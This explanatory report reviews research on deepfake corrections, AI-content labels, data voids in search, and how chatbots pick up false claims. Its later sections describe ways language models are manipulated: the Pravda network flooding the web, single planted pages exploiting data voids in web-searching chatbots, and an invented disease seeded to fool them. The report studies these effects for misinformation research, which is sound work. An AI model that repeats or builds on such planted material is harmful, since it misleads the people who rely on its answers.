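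| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so more than a third of its effect remained. In the first experiment, with 175 people, the gap between warned viewers and the control group was similar, at 0.87 against −0.40. In the third, 223 people in Britain watched an invented vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Of those who saw the deepfake, 87.5% of the unwarned and 56% of the warned judged her guilty because of it.

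Many people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, 54% of them judged Carter guilty because of what he said, compared with 12% of the control group. But Clark and Lewandowsky merged the answers "maybe", "probably" and "definitely", so some of these people only leaned towards calling it fake. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, and may have judged him like a character in a film, who is guilty in the story even though the scenes are staged. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations pointed to it.

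*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people and a control group that saw no video. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false lowered ratings of the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. In the second experiment, though, even the group that the video influenced least rated his guilt about one standard deviation above the control group. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people kept the doubtful explanation because the warning offered no other account of who was driving.

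### Newcomers who meet the fake in its correction

The warning clearly helped people who were going to see the video anyway. For someone who sees it only because a news report played it, the control group is the fairer comparison, and by that comparison the report does harm. The gap of one standard deviation is about ten times the largest rise that Ecker and colleagues' experiments could not rule out for newcomers who read only a fact-check. Some of the gap may reflect a move from disbelief to uncertainty, since the control group had heard no accusation.

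Suppose a newsroom corrects the hypothetical viral fake by playing it to 2 million people who would have seen it anyway and 2 million newcomers who would not. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 86.5% of unwarned viewers, 47.1% of viewers with the specific warning and 10.4% of the control group judged Carter guilty because of the video. At those rates, the report would create nearly as many believers (about 730,000) as it removed (about 790,000). The rates won't carry over exactly to a real politician, whom viewers already know something about. A newsroom that described the video without playing it would avoid creating most of those 730,000 believers if newcomers reacted as they do to written fact-checks. A note attached to the video mostly avoids this problem because few of its readers are newcomers.

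### Damage to a reputation

In 2021 Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political address or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that most viewers doubted the deepfakes but still thought less of the politicians. A fact-check shown straight after the video lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

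Americans who saw the fake Pelosi clip twice thought worse of her than those who saw it once, although they found it no more believable. A correction that replays a clip shows it a second time to people who have already seen it. Most of the damage to Pelosi's reputation had faded by the end of the week, so the damage matters most when a fake is released just before a vote.

Some evidence suggests that a thorough correction can do better. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers gave 443 people misinformation about invented political scandals as homemade deepfake video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. In a follow-up with 300 people, after a debriefing, researchers found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories.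 A debriefing is a much fuller correction than a label, though, because it tells people that the whole scandal was part of an experiment.

### "AI-made" and "false"

The label "AI-made" describes how an image was produced and doesn't establish whether its claim is false. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic photograph, altered to show the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. According to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), the homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original. A reader could not tell from a label of "AI-generated" or "false" that the arrest was real but the tears were fake. Many AI-made videos make no serious claim. Several of the robot videos already carried AI labels, and Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* reports that most of the political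 deepfakes in a Purdue University database were satire, advocacy or something else not intended to mislead.

The wording of a label changes its effect. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one post each, with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. "AI-generated" made almost no difference to whether people said they would share the post (a fall of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero), while the other labels made them less likely to say so. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

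If a fifth of viewers would otherwise believe the claim, 0.14 standard deviations is a drop of about 4 percentage points and 0.34 is about 8. The combined label therefore comes close to the 10 points in the worked cases, but "AI-generated" alone does not. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do and did not observe their behavior. They also used a small banner below the image, which some participants said they had missed.

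Every post in that study was misleading, so it could not show how labels affect belief in true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge true and false news posts with either AI-made or human-made images. Labels lowered belief in false claims with AI-made images, as intended. They also lowered belief in true claims with labelled AI-made images, and made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People seem to have treated the label as a judgement on whether the claim was true. That mistake would make a false caption on a genuine photograph more believable, and such photographs are common among the posts that X's volunteers try to correct.

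Labels can also make readers doubt true text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that readers doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of British adults rated labelled text as less accurate, but that the labels had few wider effects. Explaining why AI was used may reduce the loss of trust. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-made news images when the outlet said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a bare disclaimer or cited cost. The images still earned the outlet less trust than photographs did.

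### Doubt that spreads to true material

Labelling some stories can also lead readers to assume that unlabelled ones have passed a check, which Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. This matters for AI labels because many fakes will lack one. Most platforms rely on users to declare AI-made content, and a screenshot removes the hidden data that some image generators attach. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that patchy labelling could make unlabelled fakes more credible, but they cite Altay and Gilardi's work as evidence against this. Their own participants saw only one post each.

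General warnings tend to make people discount real videos as well as fake ones. In the Carter experiment, a generic reminder left people no more likely to think the deepfake was fake, yet it lowered guilt ratings by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real recording (an effect of 0.60 standard deviations). If wrongly doubting a real video is as bad as wrongly trusting a fake one, such a reminder does more good than harm only when at least a third of the videos people watch are fake. This threshold is rough because each group had about 40 people and the researchers could not show that the two drops differed. If the drops were equal, the threshold would be half. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings altogether.

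Fact-checking can cause some of the same doubt. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Hoes and colleagues tested three strategies against misinformation, and that all three lowered belief in false claims but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Spearing and colleagues' warning also made viewers trust a separate introduction to the video less. These findings are compatible with the implied truth effect if a label on one item makes people think somebody has checked the others and a general reminder doesn't. But none of these experiments compared labels with general reminders under the same conditions.

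### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Once people know that fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a former politician had made an offensive remark. Some then read an invented reply from the politician calling the story false or the video a deepfake. The reply either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

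For written stories, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. For video, the claims raised support in only one of four tests, by 0.14 standard deviations. Another experiment compared three replies to a written scandal. Alleging misinformation won slightly more support than an apology, but not significantly more than a plain denial.

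Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that video is safe from false claims of fakery. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 out of 7 when the politicians called the clip a deepfake, and at 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. These results don't contradict Schiff and colleagues, whose video experiments used silence as the comparison, because an apology confirms the accusation. Only about a sixth of the gain from calling the clip a deepfake came through a stronger suspicion that it was fake, and the rest may reflect how badly participants reacted to the apology.

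Outside the laboratory, dismissing a real recording as AI-made can fail. The Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol tried this in July 2023. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most commenters rejected his claim, partly because they thought AI couldn't imitate the recording's insider jokes and local jargon. People have less reason to rely on that argument now.

A mistaken correction can give a politician the same benefit even when nobody lies. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached the specific warning to the real recording of Carter, his average guilt rating was 1.29, against 2.18 without it. The same mistake with the influencer's real video made no significant difference. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) used a two-wave panel to test misinformation and deepfake accusations against an authentic political speech. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite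 the study as evidence that such labels can make authentic material less credible.

Fact-checking a politician who falsely dismisses a scandal as misinformation may undo the support the claim gained. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, making that claim about a written scandal raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and a fact-check rejecting it removed the advantage. This is weak evidence, because the original gain was only borderline significant. None of the experiments varied how many corrections people had seen beforehand, so they can't show whether correcting many actual fakes makes the next false claim of "deepfake" more believable. A single false claim did not lower trust in the media compared with the politician staying silent, but that is little evidence of what years of such claims would do.

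### How much of the fake to show

None of these teams compared different ways of displaying the same fake in a correction. Their experiments still bear on some of the options.

| What the correction shows | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The whole clip with a warning | Warned viewers still judged guilt partly from the video | Whether a fact-check embedded in a news report does better |
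| The clip with the false words drowned out | Clark and Lewandowsky's control group stayed near "impossible to say" | Whether it helps people who have already heard the words |
| A still frame | None from these experiments | Its effect on both newcomers and earlier viewers |
| An image with "FAKE" printed across it | Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants missed a banner below the image | Whether a mark across the picture works better |
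| A cropped image | None from these experiments | Whether people still recognise the fake |
| A description only | Written fact-checks did little harm to newcomers | A direct comparison with showing the fake |

For most standalone corrections, describing the fake without showing it looks like the safest choice. It is the obvious one for a pornographic deepfake, where any recognisable frame repeats the injury to the victim. If readers need a picture, the original may serve better than the fake. For the George Freeman deepfake, a newsroom could show only the 2020 video that Full Fact traced it to. An original also gives people evidence they can check, which may matter because many of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants relied on flaws they noticed, rather than on the warning, to judge the video fake. For a cloned voice, a newsroom can report the words without playing the clip. The warning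 experiments used videos and the labelling experiments used images or text, so it is unclear how well warnings or labels work on a voice alone.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people who have not seen the fake to a correction that shows the whole clip, a still frame, a marked frame or a cropped frame, to one that only describes the fake, or to no correction. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 400 people in each, or 2,400 in total. Repeating the test with another 2,400 people who had already seen the fake would show whether the same format works best for them. A week later, the researchers could show everyone the fake without a label to find out whether people who had read only a description recognised it.

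## Searching after a correction, and data voids

When a newsroom describes a fake video in a correction without showing it, some readers will search online for the clip using whatever they remember of the correction. If the only pages on the subject come from people promoting the claim, even a careful correction can lead readers to the fake.

### From headline to query

What people read affects what they search for next. In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) asked 600 Americans to type a news query into a search page modelled on Google News, pick one of three headlines, and then type another query, for six rounds. They estimated that the previous query accounted for about 65% of the direction of the next one, and the chosen headline for 35%. The headlines were ordinary news, not corrections. But someone whose search starts from a correction has no earlier query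 to build on, so the correction's wording may matter more.

Tripodi and Moeller point out in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* that beliefs also influence which keywords people choose. Someone who already suspects a cover-up will probably use different search terms from someone who doesn't, and so get different results.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term or topic for which little reliable material exists, so poor sources fill the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Few pages mention it, so anyone who published a few more, with a little search optimisation, could probably get them onto the first page of results. Less than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page of results.

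In the 2019 version of the report, Golebiewski and boyd list five types of void:

- Breaking news makes many people search for a name before reporters have written much about it.
- Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages about it, and then try to get the news media to repeat it. Conspiracy forums coined "crisis actors" after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, and the phrase reached national news six years later.
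- A term goes out of date, and reliable publishers stop using it while people still search for it.
- Manipulators use separate vocabularies for related ideas, so people who search in one set of words don't see pages written in the other.
- Some disturbing queries have long returned bad material, and will keep doing so until someone publishes something better.

Corrections are most likely to lead people into the first two. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman, to "Antifa", a label for militant anti-fascists. They got the word into search engines' suggested queries, and reporters began asking whether Antifa was involved. Newsweek's headline was "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". Search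 pages cut it off after "Murders", which removed the attribution and made the headline seem to confirm the rumour. VICE and Snopes later debunked the story, but early searchers had already seen the rumour. Golebiewski and boyd did not measure how many of them believed it.

### Five experiments on searching

Many media literacy guides tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, which reports five studies run between 2019 and 2021. Participants read popular recent articles and rated each one's central claim as true, false or misleading, or said they could not determine which. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

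The searchers had instructions to find evidence from a source other than the article's author. They were to search by keyword, in a search engine or on a site they trusted, and rely on the best evidence they found. If no trusted source had any, they were to look for relevant evidence "from any source, even one you don't trust".

| Study | When people judged the false articles | Comparison | Rise in the share rating them true |
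|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within two days of publication | Separate groups | 5.7 points (19%) |
| 2 | Within two days | Same people before and after searching | 7.1 points (22%) |
| 3 | Three to five months later | Same people before and after | 6.6 points (18%) |
| 4, COVID-19 only | Within three days | Same people before and after | 6.7 points (20%) |
| 5 | Within three days | Separate groups | 10.7 points |

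The percentages in brackets are relative, so in the first study the share of people who believed a false article rose from about 30% to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one true changed to false.

The fifth study used a browser extension to record the search results. Aslett and colleagues counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose clearly (by 0.29 standard deviations) among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but did not rise among those who saw only very reliable sites.

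One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the queries that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable publishers write about famine but rarely use the full phrase. More generally, 77% of queries that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. This is partly because copying a headline tends to bring up the article itself, but with the original article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. Only about 9% of queries copied a headline or address, so they made up about a quarter of the searches that returned unreliable sites.

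### How much to rely on the result

The comparison by quality of results was not randomised. People who got poor results had chosen different search terms, and may already have been readier to believe the article. The second, third and fourth studies also had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change could be ordinary variation in people's answers. The first and fifth studies avoid that problem, but in both the rise in ratings on a seven-point truth scale was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fifth, 62% of the searching group dropped out, compared with 20% of the others.

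The fact-checkers did not always agree, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the clearer cases, the rise was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked. Searching for information about a crude deepfake that experts can easily identify may therefore mislead people less than searching for information about a misleading article that is partly true.

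The instruction to accept untrusted sources might also have sent people towards poor sites. Aslett and colleagues ran an extra experiment that left out some of the instructions, and found similar effects. People in the comparison groups who searched without being asked were also more likely to believe false articles, though they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't search.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed the fifth study and argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. Participants who ended up believing a false article had used more words from its headline and made fewer queries (1.53 on average, against 1.82 for those who identified it as false). More than two years after the original searches, the researchers had a language model write queries about the same articles. The results had an average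 NewsGuard score of about 95, compared with 83 to 87 originally. The researchers suggest that scores rose because publishers had removed many false articles and search engines had demoted others.

Elsweiler and colleagues also gave 200 people fresh false articles and a search engine, and gave some of them search tips, such as using their own words. The tips made no significant difference to the quality of the search results. Everyone could search, so the experiment can't show whether searching itself raised belief.

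A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, points the other way. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Health authorities and news organisations published many reliable pages about COVID-19, which could explain the difference, but Aslett and colleagues' fourth study, in June 2020, was also about COVID-19 and found that searching increased belief.

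Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, showed people pages of search results about COVID-19, some of which had one false result near the top and were otherwise accurate. Participants distrusted the false result, and seeing it did not lower their trust in the accurate ones below it. People seem to cope with one bad result among nine good ones, but in a data void they have far fewer good results to compare it with.

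### When AI summarises the results

Many searchers now read an AI-written summary before any of the links. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Compared with a page that had no summary, summaries stressing benefits moved attitudes 0.25 standard deviations towards the summary's position, and summaries stressing harms moved them 0.27. Summaries at the top of the page had somewhat more effect on attitudes than those in the middle.

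The experiment covered matters of opinion, so it does not repeat Aslett and colleagues' test on false stories. It does suggest that a summary based on poor pages could influence more people than the pages alone would, because people can read it without clicking. A summary based on a correction would have the same advantage. Chatbots that answer from thin sources raise a similar problem.

AI can also do the checking. For *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), researchers gave a chatbot the Google results for a headline along with the picture, and it correctly classified all eight items in a trial. Eight items are too few to show how well it would do in a data void. Conversations with the chatbot lowered belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to spot it.

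### Notices on search pages

When Golebiewski and boyd began their work, search engines returned something for almost any query and never showed a notice when there was too little information. Google has since introduced three such notices. The first, in 2020, was for queries with few good matches. The second, added in 2021 for fast-moving topics, reads "It looks like these results are changing quickly" and explains that reliable sources can take time to add information. The third, from 2022, warned users that some results might not have reliable information on the topic.

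In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, in three rounds. About 1% brought up a notice, nearly always the one about poor matches. The unreliable-information notice appeared for 0.021% of queries in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024 it no longer appeared, although the quality of the results had barely changed. A model trained to recognise pages that had carried the unreliable-information notice found 29 to 58 times as many data voids as Google had marked.

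The notices were also easy to avoid. Queries restricted to one website never triggered the unreliable-information notice, even when the site had a quality score of zero, and social media users shared links to such queries. The notice about changing results appeared for at most ten queries per round, but this is weak evidence of how well it works, because some of the queries dated back to 2006 and most of the events behind them were long over.

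Even a working notice may not help much. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that one warning about unreliable sources lowered trust in accurate results, and they could not establish whether it lowered trust in false ones. At least nine of the ten results on each page were accurate, so the experiment measured the harm of a false alarm and did not test whether a notice helps in a real data void.

### Filling a void or leading people into one

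Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages from a data void is not enough, because new ones can easily take their place. Somebody has to publish better pages. A correction can be one of them, but it can also give people a reason to search.

In the sum, searchers who saw the fake belong to A. If they find a correction in the results, it raises a, the share of A that the correction reaches. Searchers who first heard of the claim from the correction belong to B, and whatever they find changes e. The correction can also increase S, because search engines base suggestions on earlier queries. If enough readers look up a phrase, the engine may suggest it to people who never saw the correction.

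Suppose that 500 of the obscure fake's 5,000 viewers search for it and find a data void. If searching raises belief by 6 points, about the average in Aslett and colleagues' first four studies, that adds 30 believers. A fact-check among the results might only cancel that rise, since even people who saw nothing but very reliable sites were no less likely to believe false articles than people who did not search. But reliable sites don't always address the claim. If a page that does lowers belief by the usual 10 points, searching would leave 50 fewer believers instead of 30 more. The fact-check would prevent 30 to 80 people from believing the fake, without any promotion.

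In the earlier example, promoting the correction to 2 million newcomers reduced the number of believers by only 25. If one newcomer in 1,000 then searches for the fake, and one in 80 of those 2,000 searchers comes to believe it, the 25 new believers cancel the gain. In Aslett and colleagues' first four studies, searching persuaded about one person in 16, but nobody had told those people beforehand that the article was false.

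It matters whether a correction is in the search index before most people search. Interest in Sutherland Springs rose and fell within days, while fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear. A newsroom can delay promoting a correction until a claim spreads, but if it also delays publishing, the first people to search find only the claim. Later publication still helps when an old fake returns. Time alone may not be enough, because in Aslett and colleagues' third study, searching raised belief in false articles months after they came out.

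The correction must also contain the words people search for. Someone who has seen the deepfake of George Freeman defecting to Reform will probably search for his name and "Reform", and Full Fact's headline includes both. An article headlined "MP targeted by deepfake" would be harder to find. People who have watched a video have no headline to copy, so including names and events probably matters more than matching an exact phrase.

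Distinctive phrases are harder to handle. If a correction leaves out "engineered famine", people who search for that phrase will have difficulty finding the correction, but putting the phrase in a widely shared headline will introduce it to people who hadn't seen it. A compromise is to use the phrase in the text of the fact-check and plainer words when promoting it. Readers of a post about "false claims of a coming famine" would probably search for "famine", which returned no unreliable sites in Aslett and colleagues' data. This is harder with "medbeds", since any useful correction has to include the coined word. Health authorities would need to publish a page about medbeds before news coverage prompts people to search for them.

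Filling a data void for one search phrase can leave similar phrases open to exploitation. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that searching for "black on white crime" had led him to a white supremacist website. News coverage of the murders then added better pages to the results for that phrase. White nationalists began using "white victims of crimes by blacks" instead, and in 2018 searches for that phrase still led to racist and inaccurate pages.

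## AI systems that read corrections

Someone who doubts a video can now ask a chatbot about it instead of using a search engine. The answer may draw on a fact-check that the person never opens, so a correction can matter even if few people read it. The correction can also do harm if the chatbot repeats the falsehood without the denial.

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. A correction can reach them in two ways. In retrieval, the chatbot looks up web pages while answering and adds text from them to its prompt, the material the model works from. Publishing or editing a page can therefore change the answer quickly. In training, a developer adjusts the model to predict a collection of text better. The model no longer has access to the pages afterwards, so editing one does not change the model until the developer trains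 on it again.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared small models that were given a false fact in the prompt with small models that learned it in training. When an ordinary model used a false fact from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. A model trained on 10,000 documents about the same fact presented it as general knowledge and stuck to it more often when the user objected. Falsehoods learned in training are therefore harder for people to check, because the chatbot doesn't name a source.

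### Reports of errors that came back as facts

In May 2024 Google added AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results. One advised mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, and news outlets around the world mocked it. A few weeks later, a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got the advice again. This time, according to 9to5Google, the summary took it from news articles about the mistake. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that one source was a Business Insider article.

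Roytburg worried that each new article about the error would help reproduce it. But the harm was probably tiny, because hardly anyone asks how much glue to put on a pizza without having heard the joke, and Google seems to have switched off the summary within days of McMillen's discovery.

In July 2023 the researcher Daniel Griffin asked two chatbots to summarise "A Short History of Searching", supposedly a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon never wrote it, but both chatbots summarised it confidently. Griffin published their answers on a blog as examples of invention. Boing Boing (2023) reports that Griffin later found the post and its links had "inadvertently poisoned" Microsoft's Bing, which treated the paper as real. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, Griffin had included a disclaimer, but nothing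 in the search results showed that the material came from chatbots. A student looking for Shannon's early work could have believed Bing's answer.

A disclaimer also failed in a deliberate test. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they left, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser" and, in at least one paper, the sentence "This entire paper is made up". That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

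Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, but others came from questions about discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common conditions. People who described their symptoms had never heard of the disease and had no reason to look it up. A correction that caused such an answer would add to S, the extra uncorrected exposures in the sum.

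The April answers more likely came from retrieval than from training data, because the first blog post appeared in March 2024 and developers usually take months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström instead explains the result through Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use for training. Later a journal article cited one of the preprints, which made the disease look better established. The journal has since retracted that article.

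After Nature described the fake disease experiment in April 2026, several AI systems began giving correct answers. Developers may have fixed some of those answers by hand, but the article seems to have helped correct the systems when a confession inside the fake paper had not. The confession was one sentence among many that treated the disease as real, so software that took other sentences from the paper would have missed it.

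### Planted pages or missing ones

Chatbots that retrieve web pages are also affected by data voids. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. It argued that the network was "grooming" the models by publishing huge numbers of articles for AI systems to absorb.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each from several accounts in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports",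 which still gives it more credit than it deserves.

Citations of Pravda sites depended heavily on the question. Three of the 13 questions concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and these produced none of the 34 citations. The other ten were narrow. Five from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations, and five that the researchers based on details only Pravda sites had covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20. The researchers argue that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

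*LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, and for including in its count answers that repeated a claim to flag it as disinformation. That could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. But the study is small, and its 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so a different 13 might have given a noticeably different figure.

The two explanations also overlap. A propagandist who invents an event that no one else has written about both creates a data void and fills it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who Russian state media said was killed in a strike on Ukraine. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's work on AI and foreign influence, agrees that chatbots do well on events that many outlets have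 covered.

A more recent experiment found that a single web page can be enough to fill a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The pages turned up in 31% of answers. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a page included a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The 31% counts any appearance of the material, whether or not the answer endorsed it, and the questions already contained the unusual terms, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see the material.

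When a chatbot has little else to retrieve, a single accurate page may also be enough to shape its answer, which is encouraging for fact-checkers. The page may not even need to be in the user's language. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, described cases in which a chatbot found and explained a debunking that existed only in Turkish. Retrieving pages across languages could also help in languages with few reliable publishers. Sadeghi reports that chatbots were especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

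### How often chatbots repeat false claims

The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard carried out the most recent of these audits, collecting answers in mid-July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access, and NPR judged the answers.

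About three quarters of the time, the chatbots debunked the stories. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot they questioned rejected the premise, as did Google's AI Overview. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta's chatbot attributed an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

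NPR then compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting a failure only when nothing challenged the false story. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of links, but the AI summaries above those links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google disagreed with NPR's methods and called the questions rare. Ordinary users probably do see fewer errors, since they seldom ask about obscure foreign propaganda.

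Error rates in NewsGuard's earlier audits varied widely. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports a rate of 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later. In 2025 the rate ranged from 10% for Anthropic's Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's model, according to The Decoder. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims in January 2026. These figures don't form a reliable trend because the false claims changed from one audit to the next. NPR's failure rate of about a quarter is close to January's 28%, but NPR sorted answers by its own rules, so the two may not measure the same thing.

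NewsGuard also sells a product, FAILSafe, that supplies AI companies with data debunking false claims, so it gains if companies believe that their chatbots need help. This makes NPR's separate judgement of the July answers, and university studies such as the one by Alyukov and colleagues, more valuable, though it isn't a reason to dismiss NewsGuard's audits.

None of these audits shows whether publishing a correction changes an AI system's answer. Full Fact tried to find out in 2026. Its reporters asked several versions of Gemini, along with Grok and ChatGPT, a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards.

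Over the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 from before it published its fact-checks and six from after. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real gave the right answer once the fact-check was out, and some answers to other questions cited Full Fact's articles. Five of the six later errors had persisted from before publication. For instance, two Gemini models still called an AI-made picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real. The sixth error was new. Grok no longer wrongly attributed a remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but it denied that he was the mayor.

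Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it left uncorrected, so other outlets' coverage could explain some of the improvement. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said the consumer version "consistently debunked" the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developers' channel and given the model links to posts instead of the images themselves. The companies' objections are more about how often the chatbots fail than about whether publishing a correction helped.

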